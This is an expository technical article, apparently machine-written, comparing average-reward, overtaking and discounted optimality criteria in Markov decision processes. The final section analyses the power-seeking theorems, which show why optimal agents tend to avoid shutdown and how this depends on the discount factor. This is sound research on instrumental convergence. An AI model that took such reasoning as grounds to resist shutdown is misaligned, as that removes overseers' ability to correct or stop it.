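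The quantity inside the limit is the expected lead if the process stops at a step chosen uniformly at random from the first T. In the example, the lead alternates between 2 − c and −c, so its average tends to 1 − c. NOW is better if c is below 1, LATER is better if c is above 1, and they tie if c equals 1.

*An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting* (Denardo and Miller, 1968) confirmed Veinott's conjecture that finite problems always have a stationary policy that is average-overtaking optimal. *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Lippman, 1969) then proved that in finite problems the average-overtaking-optimal policies are exactly the bias-optimal ones.

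Under a stationary policy, the expected total after T steps is gT plus the bias, plus a fluctuation that either dies out or repeats with an average of zero. When two policies have the same gain, one's average lead over the other is therefore the difference between their biases. NOW and LATER both have a gain of 1, and their biases are 1/2 and c − 1/2, which differ by 1 − c. Jonsson notes that in infinite problems an average-overtaking-optimal policy is always bias-optimal, but the converse can fail.

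Averaging also loses some distinctions that plain overtaking makes. Suppose u's running total exceeds v's by 1 at steps 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, and equals it at every other step. Overtaking ranks u above v, but average overtaking ranks them equally, because the steps where they differ become so rare that the average difference tends to zero. Stationary policies in finite problems never produce such a pair, because their fluctuations repeat at fixed intervals.

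### Five axioms and what follows from them

Average overtaking might look like one convenient repair among many. Jonsson's main result is that a few plausible conditions leave little choice. He considers rankings that may leave some pairs of streams unranked, and lists five axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement | Average reward | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to each period | A stream that is never worse and sometimes better ranks higher | Fails | Holds |
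| Equal treatment of periods | Exchanging the rewards of two steps leaves a stream equally good | Holds | Fails |
| Consistency with truncations | If u beats v whenever zeros replace all rewards after step n, for every large n, then u is at least as good as v | Holds | Holds |
| Stationarity | Putting the same reward in front of both streams does not change their ranking | Holds | Holds |
| Translation invariance | Adding the same stream to both does not change their ranking | Holds | Holds |

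Average reward fails the sensitivity axiom because STAY and WASTE have the same average reward. Discounting fails the equal treatment axiom because a reward of 1 is worth more on the first step than on the second. Overtaking and average overtaking satisfy all five axioms.

In the NOW and LATER example, a ranking that satisfies the axioms may leave the two actions uncompared, but if it compares them, it must switch from NOW to LATER at c = 1. If u is NOW's stream, then LATER's is (c, u). Suppose LATER is at least as good as NOW. By stationarity, we can put c in front of both, so (c, c, u) is at least as good as (c, u), and hence at least as good as u, which equals (2, 0, u). Equal treatment makes (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …) equally good, and adding (1, 0, u) to both shows that (2, 0, u) and (1, 1, u) are equally good. So (c, c, u) is at least as good as (1, 1, u), and by sensitivity c must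 be at least 1. The same reasoning shows that NOW can be at least as good as LATER only if c is at most 1.

Jonsson's Theorem 1 extends this to every finite problem. If a ranking satisfies the five axioms, any policy it ranks as optimal among stationary policies is also average-overtaking optimal among them, and therefore bias-optimal. The converse is false, because plain overtaking satisfies the axioms but may have no optimal policy. Jonsson could not determine whether the theorem still holds when the comparison includes non-stationary policies, or whether it needs the truncation axiom.

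He also gives a shorter set of axioms that includes a compensation principle. Under this principle, a reward equal to a stream's long-run average exactly compensates for delaying the stream by one step. NOW's average is 1, so a reward of 1 compensates for delaying it. Together with sensitivity and translation invariance, the compensation principle yields average overtaking on all streams from stationary policies.

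Any ranking that satisfies the five axioms puts a stream with a higher long-run average above one with a lower average, so it favours INVEST however large the first loss is. Anyone who finds this absurd has to reject an axiom, and equal treatment is the obvious candidate. How objectionable that is depends on what the steps represent. If each step is a generation, giving up equal treatment means counting some people's welfare for less because of when they live, which Ramsey objected to. If the steps belong to a single project that may fail, the case for equal treatment is weaker. Ramsey assumed that no misfortune would destroy the savings, and named wars and earthquakes as the most serious factor his theory left out.

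### The price of ranking everything

Average overtaking still leaves some pairs of streams unranked. One such pair is a constant 1/2 and the stream from the previous section that pays 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four and so on. The difference between their running totals swings between ever larger positive and negative values, and so does the average of that difference over time.

A rule that ranked every pair of streams while keeping sensitivity and equal treatment would be more satisfying. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that such rankings exist, but his proof does not construct one. Zame (2007) showed in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that no explicitly definable ranking can be proved, from the standard axioms of mathematics, to be complete, transitive, sensitive to every period and impartial between periods.

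The core of the argument uses streams of zeros and ones produced by fair coin flips. Suppose that we have a complete ranking of this kind, and that the event "one random stream beats another" has a definite probability. Rearranging finitely many flips doesn't affect the ranking, so by a standard theorem this probability is 0 or 1. It cannot be 1, because each of two random streams has the same chance of beating the other. It must therefore be 0, which means that the two streams in almost every pair are equally good. Turning over the first coin in one stream produces another random stream, which is almost certainly as good as the other stream in the pair, and therefore as good as the original. But by sensitivity it must be strictly better or strictly worse than the original, so the event cannot have a definite probability.

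The axiom of choice, which asserts that certain selections exist without giving a rule for making them, implies that some sets have no probability. Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that no explicitly defined set can be proved to be one of these non-measurable sets, and Zame's conclusion follows. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction to Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen found an error in a preliminary theorem but confirmed the main results. Luc Lauwers reached a similar conclusion by a different method, for streams of zeros and ones.

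Ord's work shows what is involved in extending the overtaking order to rank every pair of streams. He gives each endless sum a value among the hyperreals, an extension of the real numbers that includes infinite ones. Building them requires choosing, for every set of steps, whether that set or its complement counts as "large". One stream overtakes another if and only if it beats it under every way of making these choices. Any single way ranks every pair, but arbitrarily. For example, NOW beats LATER for every c below 2 if the set of odd-numbered steps is large, but LATER beats NOW for every c above 0 if the set of even-numbered steps is large.

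Neither threshold is 1, so by the argument above, a ranking of this kind must break an axiom, and it breaks stationarity. Suppose c = 1 and the odd steps are large, so that NOW wins. Putting an extra step with the same reward in front of both streams moves NOW's leads of 1 to the even steps and its leads of −1 to the odd steps, so LATER wins instead. An agent that restarted the count at each step would plan to choose LATER tomorrow but choose NOW when tomorrow came. Geometric discounting prevents this kind of reversal.

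*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) shows that no complete and sensitive ranking exists, even with the axiom of choice, if the ranking must also stay the same under any rearrangement of periods applied to both streams. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) weakens the sensitivity condition instead, and proves that an impartial ranking can then be constructed exactly when some impartial numerical score exists.

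These impossibility results matter less for an agent in a finite problem, because it does not have to rank every conceivable stream. Average overtaking ranks all the streams that stationary policies can produce, and one of those policies is always optimal.

### Choosing across a gap

An agent that uses plain overtaking does face gaps. When c is between 0 and 2, the criterion doesn't rank NOW and LATER, so the agent has to choose on some other basis, such as a default. Unlike a tie, a gap can remain after a small change in rewards. An extra 0.1 for one of two tied options would settle the choice, but at c = 1, adding 0.1 to NOW's first reward changes its leads from 1 and −1 to 1.1 and −0.9, which leaves the options unranked.

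This makes it possible to exploit a careless agent. Suppose that c = 1 and the agent is due to receive NOW. Before the process starts, a trader offers to exchange NOW for LATER, for a fee of 0.1 taken from the first reward. LATER minus the fee is not worse than NOW, so the agent may accept. The trader then offers NOW back for another 0.1, and again the agent may accept. The agent then has NOW again, but its running total is 0.2 lower at every date. Each exchange adds only 0.1 in fees, well within the gap, so the trader can repeat this, and a thousand exchanges cost the agent 100.

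The scheme works only on an agent that considers each offer in isolation and accepts whatever the criterion does not forbid. An agent that trades only for something strictly better never pays the trader anything. The drawback is that, at c = 1.99, it would also turn down a free exchange of NOW for LATER.

An agent can also avoid the loss by comparing whole plans. "Exchange twice" leaves it 0.2 behind "never exchange" at every date, so that plan fails even the weak version of the overtaking criterion. But the agent has to stick to its plan. If it makes the first exchange and then considers only the future, it faces another gap and may accept the second offer. It can protect itself by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse than that. Its choices then depend on its history, so its policy is stationary only if the state includes a record of past trades.

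Average overtaking closes the gap by making NOW and LATER tie at c = 1. Any fee then makes an exchange a strict loss, so the agent refuses the first offer. More generally, if an agent trades among streams from stationary policies and accepts only exchanges that leave it at least as well off, then by transitivity it can't end up with its original stream minus a fee.

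## What happens as the discount factor approaches one

In the running example, a discounting agent ranks STAY first at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.999 it ranks INVEST first, then STAY, then WASTE, which is also the overtaking order. In finite problems, a discounting agent with γ close enough to one always chooses a policy with the highest gain and, among those, the highest bias. In infinite problems, this agreement can fail completely.

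### Gain, bias and a remainder

Take a stationary policy in a finite problem, and split each expected reward into the gain g and a difference from the gain. After discounting, the gain contributes g(1 + γ + γ² + …) = g/(1−γ). The differences contribute (r₀ − g) + γ(r₁ − g) + γ²(r₂ − g) + …, which tends to the bias h as γ approaches one. From any starting state, therefore,

V_γ = g/(1−γ) + h + terms that vanish as γ → 1.

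Dewanto and Gallagher trace this formula to Blackwell's 1962 work. In the running example, the vanishing terms are exactly zero, because each action's reward differs from its gain only on the first step, which has a weight of 1:

- STAY is worth 1/(1−γ).
- INVEST is worth 1.1/(1−γ) − 11.1.
- WASTE is worth 1/(1−γ) − 11.

At γ = 0.999, this makes INVEST worth 1,100 − 11.1 = 1,088.9, the same as the direct calculation.

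The two-state machine does have a remainder. If the owner always repairs the machine when it is worn, a sound machine is worth 3/(1−γ) + 2 + (1−γ)/(1 + γ/2). The remainder is the last term, which is about 0.07 at γ = 0.9 and 0.007 at γ = 0.99.

If we ignore the remainder, the formula implies that the agent prefers the policy with the higher gain once the difference in gain, multiplied by the effective horizon, exceeds the difference in bias. INVEST has 0.1 more gain than STAY and 11.1 less bias, so the agent prefers INVEST only when the effective horizon exceeds 111 steps.

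Dewanto and Gallagher also give an identity that holds at every γ. The average of a policy's discounted value over the states, weighted by how often the policy visits each state in the long run, is exactly g/(1−γ). Under the repair policy, the machine is sound two thirds of the time. At γ = 0.9, the discounted value is about 32.07 for a sound machine and 25.86 for a worn one, and the weighted average is 30, or 3/(1−γ). Scoring policies by this average therefore ranks them by gain, even at γ = 0.5. The discount factor can affect the ranking only when some starting states get more weight than their share of the policy's long-run visits.

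### Veinott's ladder

We can write the vanishing terms as c₁(1−γ) + c₂(1−γ)² + …, where the coefficients depend on the policy and the starting state. When γ is close enough to one, the first term on which two policies differ determines which has the higher value, much as the first differing letter determines the alphabetical order of two words.

In 1969, Veinott defined a sequence of increasingly strict optimality criteria. A policy is n-discount optimal if, from every starting state, its discounted value minus that of any other policy, divided by (1−γ)ⁿ, has a lower limit of at least zero as γ approaches one. The sequence starts with average optimality at n = −1, followed by bias optimality at n = 0. Each further criterion brings in one more coefficient from the expansion of discounted value in powers of 1−γ. A policy that satisfies every criterion is Blackwell optimal, meaning it is optimal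 at every discount factor above some threshold below one.

Rung 1 concerns the timing of rewards that have the same total. Suppose one route to a final state gives a reward of 2 immediately, and another gives 1 now and 1 on the next step. The routes have the same gain and bias, but their discounted values are 2 and 1 + γ = 2 − (1−γ). The coefficient of (1−γ), c₁, is therefore 0 for the first route and −1 for the second, so the first route ranks higher.

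The same criterion breaks the tie between NOW and LATER. NOW's lead in discounted value is 2/(1+γ) − c, which tends to 1 − c as γ approaches one, so the discounting agent's switching point tends to c = 1, where average overtaking also switches. At exactly c = 1, average overtaking ranks the two equally, but NOW's discounted value is higher by (1−γ)/(1+γ) for every γ < 1. Blackwell optimality is therefore still slightly impatient. It always ranks a reward of 1 on the first step above a reward of 1 on the second, which violates the axiom of equal treatment of periods.

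*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly returns to a junction between two loops. The first loop gives rewards of 2 and then 0, and the second gives 0 and then 2. Always taking the first has a bias of 1/2, and always taking the second has a bias of −1/2. But an agent that takes the second loop just once, and otherwise takes the first, loses only 2(1−γ). This loss vanishes as γ approaches one, so bias does not count the single detour as a loss. Taking the second loop every time loses 2(1−γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 2/(1+γ), which tends to 1. Bias therefore counts an endless series of detours as a loss, but only at rung 1 does each individual detour count.

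Veinott showed that in a problem with N states, a policy that satisfies level N of the hierarchy of sensitive optimality criteria is already Blackwell optimal, so only finitely many levels are needed. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues lowered the general bound to N − 2 in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026). They also proved that a number of levels proportional to √N is enough when transitions are deterministic and rewards have a fixed maximum size.

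### Why Blackwell-optimal policies exist

Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite problem has a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) outline a proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*.

For a fixed stationary policy, the Bellman equation without the maximum is a set of linear equations, one for each state. Solving them gives each state's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values from a given state is also such a ratio, so it is zero either for every γ or at only finitely many. A finite problem has finitely many states and deterministic stationary policies, so there is a threshold below one above which the order of the policies' values in each state no longer changes. A policy that is optimal at one γ between this threshold and one is therefore optimal at every γ in that range.

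It also follows that the range of discount factors splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes. In the running example, STAY is optimal up to 110/111 and INVEST is optimal from there on.

The same policy can be optimal on several separate intervals. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions, each of which leads eventually to a final state with no further reward:

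- The first pays 1 at once.
- The second pays 0, then 6, then −8, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ².
- The third pays 0, then 8/3, then −16/9, so it is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

The first action is best below γ = 1/4, the second is best between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first is best again above 1/2. At exactly 3/4, the third action is also worth 1 and ties with the first. Grand-Clément and Petrik also proved that two policies can alternate as the optimal policy over any number of intervals, with arbitrary boundaries. So a designer who finds the same best policy at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 can't conclude that it will stay best up to one.

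The example also shows the difference between two thresholds that earlier work often confused. When γ is above 1/2, the Blackwell-optimal action is always among the optimal ones. But an agent that solves the problem at γ = 3/4 might pick the third action, which is not Blackwell optimal. The Blackwell discount factor is the threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, and here it is 3/4. Finding a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving a discounted problem requires this higher threshold.

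### How close to one is close enough

No single γ is close enough to one for all problems. Suppose that an agent receives 1 per step, and can instead accept a one-off cost C on the first step in return for 1 + ε on every later step. Accepting is better when

−C + (1+ε)γ/(1−γ) > 1/(1−γ), that is, when γ > (C+1)/(C+1+ε).

For INVEST, C = 10 and ε = 0.1, so the threshold is 11/11.1 = 110/111. The threshold corresponds to an effective horizon of 1 + (C+1)/ε steps. With C still at 10, this is 11,001 steps for ε = 0.001 and about 11 million for ε = 0.000001. The threshold approaches one as ε shrinks to zero, so for any γ below one, a discounted agent turns down some permanent improvement that an average-reward agent accepts.

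A general bound must therefore depend on how finely the rewards and probabilities can vary. Grand-Clément and Petrik assumed that they are all fractions with a common denominator. If the Blackwell discount factor is above zero, it is bounded by a point where two policies' values cross, which is a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1. Results from number theory give a minimum distance between different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, so the crossing can't be arbitrarily close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues credit the first bound of this type to Andersson and Miltersen's 2009 work on two-player games. Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound needs no assumptions about which states can be reached from which, but it is extremely loose. In the running example, with rewards multiplied by ten to make them whole numbers, it guarantees only that an effective horizon of about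 10⁴² steps is enough, while the true figure is 111.

Later work has brought the bound down a long way. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, improved it and gave the first bounds for the rungs of Veinott's ladder above average optimality. Allamigeon and colleagues corrected a number-theoretic step in that work and obtained much sharper results by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. For N states, whole-number rewards of size at most W, and transition probabilities with common denominator M, they proved that

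γ/(1−γ) ≤ 4 W M^(N−1) × B

at the Blackwell discount factor, where B is the largest binomial coefficient for N + 1 items. The running example has N = 4, W = 100, M = 1 and B = 10, so an effective horizon of more than 4,001 steps is certain to be enough.

Some problems with random transitions require very long effective horizons. Allamigeon and colleagues constructed a family of such problems, including one with ten states. In it, the agent can rest for a reward of 0 or take a reward of −1 to attempt a chain of nine steps. Each step succeeds with probability 1/10, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. If all nine succeed, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever. An attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, so the agent expects to lose about a billion in total reward before it succeeds. An average-reward agent tries at once, but for a discounted agent, trying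 is worthwhile only if the effective horizon exceeds about a billion steps.

Deterministic problems need shorter effective horizons, at least for average optimality. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a result of Zwick and Paterson that an effective horizon of 8WN³ is always enough to get the highest gain. Blackwell optimality may need a much longer one, and the known upper and lower bounds for it are far apart. Individual problems can also need a much shorter horizon than the worst case. In one small grid-navigation task, Dewanto and Gallagher found empirically that a γ of about 0.83 was enough.

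Grand-Clément and Petrik used the bounds to show that linear programming can find Blackwell-optimal policies in polynomial time. Their proof relies on the fact that even when 1−γ is extremely small, it can be written with a manageable number of digits. Repeatedly applying the Bellman equation could take far too many rounds at such a γ.

### Too close for the computer

On a computer, γ can also be too close to one. As γ approaches one, the gain term g/(1−γ) grows without limit, the bias stays the same size, and the later terms shrink. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the smaller terms are eventually lost to rounding when added to the gain term.

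Suppose the two earlier routes, one paying 2 and then 0 and the other paying 1 and then 1, both lead to a reward of 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9999, each is worth about 10,000, and they differ by 1−γ = 0.0001. In the 32-bit format common in machine learning, neighbouring numbers around 10,000 are about 0.001 apart, so the difference is lost in rounding. In a 64-bit format, the same problem appears when the effective horizon reaches about a hundred million steps.

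Dewanto and Gallagher call this a paradox. In exact arithmetic, any γ above the Blackwell discount factor gives a Blackwell-optimal policy. In practice, a γ very close to one may give a policy that is optimal only in gain, or in gain and bias. They conclude that γ should lie above the Blackwell discount factor but below a ceiling that depends on the implementation. Such a γ may not exist. In the ten-state problem above, γ must differ from 1 by less than about a billionth, but the 32-bit floating-point format has no number between 0.99999994 and 1.

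### When there is no last crossing

Blackwell's theorem relies on the problem being finite. Suppose an agent can wait as long as it likes, receiving 0 per step while it waits. If it stops after n steps, it receives n/(n+1) per step for ever. This problem has infinitely many states because the state must record how long the agent has waited.

Waiting n steps is worth γⁿ × n/(n+1) × 1/(1−γ). One more step of waiting raises the rate to (n+1)/(n+2) but multiplies the total by γ. It pays when

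γ > n(n+2)/(n+1)² = 1 − 1/(n+1)², that is, when n + 1 < 1/√(1−γ).

The best waiting time is therefore about 1/√(1−γ), the square root of the effective horizon.

| γ | Effective horizon | Best waiting time | Reward per step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | about 10 | 0.909 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | about 100 | 0.990 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | 0.999 |

Each of these agents does well, because its waiting time is a small fraction of its horizon, and the fraction shrinks as γ rises. But however long the agent has already waited, if γ is close enough to one, it does better to wait another step. The limiting policy therefore waits for ever and earns nothing, and it is not optimal at any γ above zero.

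The proof of Blackwell's theorem fails here because there are infinitely many policies, one for each waiting time. The values of neighbouring policies cross at 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and these points converge to one, so there is no last crossing. No average-optimal policy exists either, because the available gains of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on approach 1 without reaching it. An agent that accepts a gain within 1% of that limit can stop waiting after 99 steps.

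*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a related example with a single reward of (k−1)/k for acting at step k. An agent that maximises its total reward over a lifetime of m steps waits until step m to act, so in the limit as m goes to infinity, it never acts.

There may also be no last crossing in robust problems, where the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and plans for the worst of them. If the set has finitely many corners for each state and action, the polynomial argument still works, and Grand-Clément and Petrik extended their bound to this case. But *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) constructs a robust problem in which the values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches one. The preferred action therefore keeps changing, and no policy is Blackwell optimal, even among those that use the whole history.

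### Weights that are not geometric

An agent can also become more patient as it ages, if its weights decline more slowly than any geometric sequence. Hutter compared such weights with average reward. Let w₁, w₂, … be weights that never increase and have a finite sum. At age k, the agent values the future at

V_k = (w_k r_k + w_{k+1} r_{k+1} + …) / (w_k + w_{k+1} + …),

a weighted average of the rewards still to come. Its horizon at that age is (w_k + w_{k+1} + …)/w_k. For geometric weights, this is 1/(1−γ) at every age. For weights of 1/(k(k+1)), it is k + 1, so the agent looks about as far ahead as it has already lived. Both kinds of agent keep their plans consistent, because they attach the weights to fixed dates.

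Hutter's main result is that if V_k and the average reward from the first step onwards both converge, their limits are equal. This holds for any bounded stream of rewards, whether or not it comes from a Markov decision process. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, convergence of the average reward guarantees convergence of V_k, and the converse holds if the horizon grows at most in proportion to age.

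Three streams of ones and zeros show the differences:

| Stream | Average reward | V_k, geometric weights | V_k, weights 1/(k(k+1)) | V_k, weights 1/(k ln² k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 alternate | 1/2 | alternates between 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | swings between almost 0 and almost 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between almost 0 and almost 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

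A geometric discounter has a fixed horizon, so once the runs are much longer than that horizon, it gives little weight to anything beyond the current run. With weights of 1/(k ln² k), the horizon grows faster than age, so V_k averages over more and more runs even when each run is twice as long as the last.

Hutter's limit holds the discount weights fixed while the agent's age grows without bound, rather than moving γ toward one. It compares values along a given reward stream, not the policies that each criterion would choose. As with average reward, anything that happens in a finite stretch of time does not affect the limit.

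However, an agent that grows more patient with age need not wait forever. Suppose that at age K, an agent with weights 1/(k(k+1)) gets the option to wait for a better rate. The weights from age K + n onwards add up to 1/(K+n), so waiting n steps is worth n/((n+1)(K+n)), which is highest at n = √K. At age 10,000, the agent waits 100 steps, about as long as a geometric discounter with γ = 0.9999. An agent that gets the option at a later age waits longer, but it still eventually stops and collects.

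## Power-seeking theorems and their dependence on the discount factor

So far the reward function has stayed fixed while the rule for adding up rewards varied. The power-seeking theorems instead hold the environment fixed and concern how many reward functions would lead an optimal agent to the same choice. They are an attempt to formalize instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will take many of the same intermediate steps. For example, someone who has to reach a random point on Earth as fast as possible will probably start by driving to an airport. If staying switched on is similarly useful for most goals, an agent with any of those goals has a reason to resist shutdown.

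Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, stated this idea in terms of Markov decision processes. They assumed deterministic transitions and drew each state's reward independently from the same distribution. Their 2021 version, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, dropped both assumptions. Both versions cover finite problems, optimal policies and rewards that depend only on the current state. Some results hold at every discount factor, but the ones that apply to the most environments hold only for average reward.

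### POWER

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve goals in general. Take a distribution over reward functions R, and let V_R(s, γ) be the best discounted value obtainable from state s under R. Then

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average over R of [ V_R(s, γ) − R(s) ].

The subtraction removes the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ turns the rest of the discounted sum into a weighted average of future rewards, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches one.

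Suppose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In a shutdown state the agent has no choices, so its POWER is the mean reward, 1/2, for any γ. If the agent can instead move to any of k absorbing states on the next step, it picks the one with the highest reward. The expected maximum of k uniform draws is k/(k+1), so POWER is 2/3 with two options, 3/4 with three and 0.99 with ninety-nine, again for any γ.

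POWER depends on γ when the agent has to wait for its options. If the agent must take ℓ forced steps before it reaches a state with POWER P, its current POWER is (1−γ^ℓ)/2 + γ^ℓ P. Three options after one forced step therefore give 1/2 + γ/4, which exceeds the 2/3 from two immediate options only when γ is above 2/3. With fifty forced steps, this threshold rises to about 0.992.

As γ approaches one, POWER approaches the optimal gain from the state, averaged over reward functions. In this limit, forced steps and choices that the agent can undo don't affect POWER. Turner and colleagues proved that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ times the range of the rewards. In a communicating problem, all states have the same POWER in the limit. An average-reward agent can therefore lose POWER only through an irreversible transition. In a deterministic problem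 it can't gain POWER, because it can already reach any state that it could reach after a move.

### What "most reward functions" means

POWER measures states, but predicting behaviour requires a measure of actions. The optimality probability of an action is the probability that some optimal policy takes it, for a reward function drawn from a given distribution. This probability depends on the distribution, and a suitably chosen distribution could favour any action.

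The 2021 version counts permutations of reward functions instead of picking one distribution over them. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all functions we get by permuting its rewards among the states. "Most reward functions favour A over B" means that, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour A as strictly favour B.

A simplified Pac-Man can die at once to a ghost, or stay alive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. All three outcomes are final, and only the final outcome counts. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, which together form an orbit. Death gets the 10 in two of the six, so it is optimal for a third of the orbit. The same holds for any three different rewards.

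"Most" is a weak condition here, since exactly half of an orbit is enough, and an orbit in which every member is indifferent also qualifies. The definition gives every permutation the same weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others to be the reward function someone specifies.

### A symmetry that works at every discount factor

Suppose an agent stands between two corridors of equal length. The left one leads to a room with one place to stay, and the right one to a room with two. Take any reward function that makes going left strictly better, and suppose we exchange the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right. The agent can now collect on the right what it could have collected on the left, at the same time steps, and it has one more option. Going right is now strictly better. This exchange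 pairs every reward function that makes left strictly better with a different one that makes right strictly better, so every orbit contains at least as many of the second kind as of the first. The argument does not depend on γ, because the exchange leaves the timing of the rewards unchanged.

Proposition 6.9 of the 2021 version states this in general, for every γ from 0 to 1. It requires that the trajectories available after one action include a relabelled copy of every trajectory available after the other, step by step. The agent must also have no other way into the states involved. One extra forced step in the right-hand corridor breaks the match because the rewards in the right-hand room then arrive a step late. Turner and colleagues describe these symmetries as hard to satisfy.

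### Why average reward needs less symmetry

The average-reward results do not depend on the path a policy takes to its long-run behavior. They are based on the recurrent state distribution, which is the share of time that a policy spends in each state in the long run. For the machine whose owner always repairs it, the distribution is 2/3 sound and 1/3 worn. A policy's gain is the average of the state rewards weighted by these shares. Two policies with the same recurrent state distribution therefore have the same gain, even if they reach it by different paths.

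Comparing options then requires matching only the places where an agent can end up. Theorem 6.13 concerns two sets of recurrent state distributions. If the first contains a relabelled copy of the second, and neither shares states with the remaining alternatives, then for most reward functions the average-optimal policies tend to end up in the first. Corollary 6.14 applies to a state in which the agent can stay for ever. If the agent can be sure of reaching at least one other such state, then for most reward functions it is average-optimal to end up somewhere other than the first state.

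The agent may still pass through the first state on its way elsewhere. For example, a robot that could idle forever in the middle of a room probably won't, but it may well cross the middle. Shutdown is different because the agent cannot leave it, so an agent that ends up elsewhere must avoid shutdown altogether.

With independent, identically distributed rewards, Turner and colleagues could calculate exact shares of reward functions in the limit as γ approaches one. If every available policy ends in a single state, each final state is equally likely to be the best. In a small grid world with eleven such states, ten elevenths of reward functions have Blackwell-optimal policies that avoid a given final state. If that state is shutdown, and the agent will be forced into it unless it takes some preventive action, then prevention is optimal for the same ten elevenths, "no matter how complex the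 preventative action", whereas for a discounting agent with a fixed γ, the length of that action matters a great deal.

### Shutdown or a long path

Suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or take a path of d forced steps. At the end of the path, it chooses one of k final states and stays there forever. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

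Let x be the reward in the shutdown state, y₁ to y_d the rewards along the path and M the best reward among the k final states. After multiplying both values by 1−γ and leaving out the common delay, shutdown is worth x and the path is worth

W = (1−γ)(y₁ + γy₂ + … + γ^(d−1) y_d) + γ^d M.

W is a weighted average of rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1. Since x is uniform, it exceeds W with probability 1−W. The average of W is (1−γ^d)/2 + γ^d k/(k+1), so

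probability that shutdown is optimal = (1−γ^d)/2 + γ^d/(k+1).

The first term is the weight on the journey times one half, because the rewards on the way are as good on average as the reward for shutdown. The second is the weight on the destination times the chance that shutdown beats all k final states. With k = 99, the probabilities are:

| γ | d = 1 | d = 50 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.497 | 0.500 |
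| 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.204 | 0.500 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.320 |
| limit as γ → 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 and a path of fifty steps is almost equally likely to favour shutdown or the walk. Its effective horizon is ten steps, so it mainly compares the reward for shutdown with the rewards for the first part of the walk. Increasing the number of final states from 99 to a million would lower the probability that it favours shutdown by only about 0.00005.

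A short horizon has no such effect when the alternatives are as close as shutdown. If d = 0, the agent chooses directly among shutdown and the k final states, and the probability that shutdown is optimal is 1/(k+1) at every γ. This is the symmetrical case that Proposition 6.9 covers. The agent with γ = 0.9 then avoids shutdown for 99% of reward functions, as the most patient agent does. The effect of the discount factor therefore depends on how long it takes to get from the decision to the options that staying on would preserve.

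### From average reward to a discount factor near one

Designers who discount use a γ below one, so it matters how much of the average-reward theory still applies. Turner and colleagues proved that POWER is continuous in γ, including at γ = 1. So if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another under average reward, it also does at every γ close enough to one. How close γ must be depends on the problem, as in the comparison between two immediate options and three later ones.

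This continuity concerns POWER, and the action with more POWER need not be optimal for most reward functions. In one of the paper's examples with uniform rewards, an agent chooses between a state that leads to three final states and a state that leads to only two of them. In the limit as γ approaches one, the first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But going to the first state is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For the rest, the agent can reach the best final state sooner through the second state.

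The 2021 version leaves the link between optimality under average reward and optimality at a γ just below one to future work. In the uniform example above, the two agree in the limit because exact ties between final states have probability zero. When ties are common, the two can disagree at every γ below one.

If d = 2 and k = 2, there are six states: the starting state, shutdown, two on the path and two final ones. If four states have a reward of 1 and two have a reward of 0, the zeros can be arranged in 15 ways.

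| Agent | Shutdown strictly better | Path strictly better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Any γ strictly between 0 and 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

By the definition of "most", the average-reward agent tends to avoid shutdown and the discounting agent tends to choose it, even at γ = 0.999999. In seven of the nine ties, both choices eventually give a reward of 1 per step forever, but the path that avoids shutdown includes a step with zero reward. This finite loss lowers the discounted return but doesn't change the average reward.

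If the six rewards all differ slightly, the ties disappear, and an agent with γ close enough to one avoids shutdown in two thirds of the permutations. But the smaller the differences, the closer to one γ must be. Rewards of only 0 and 1 are common in reinforcement learning, so the exception is not unusual.

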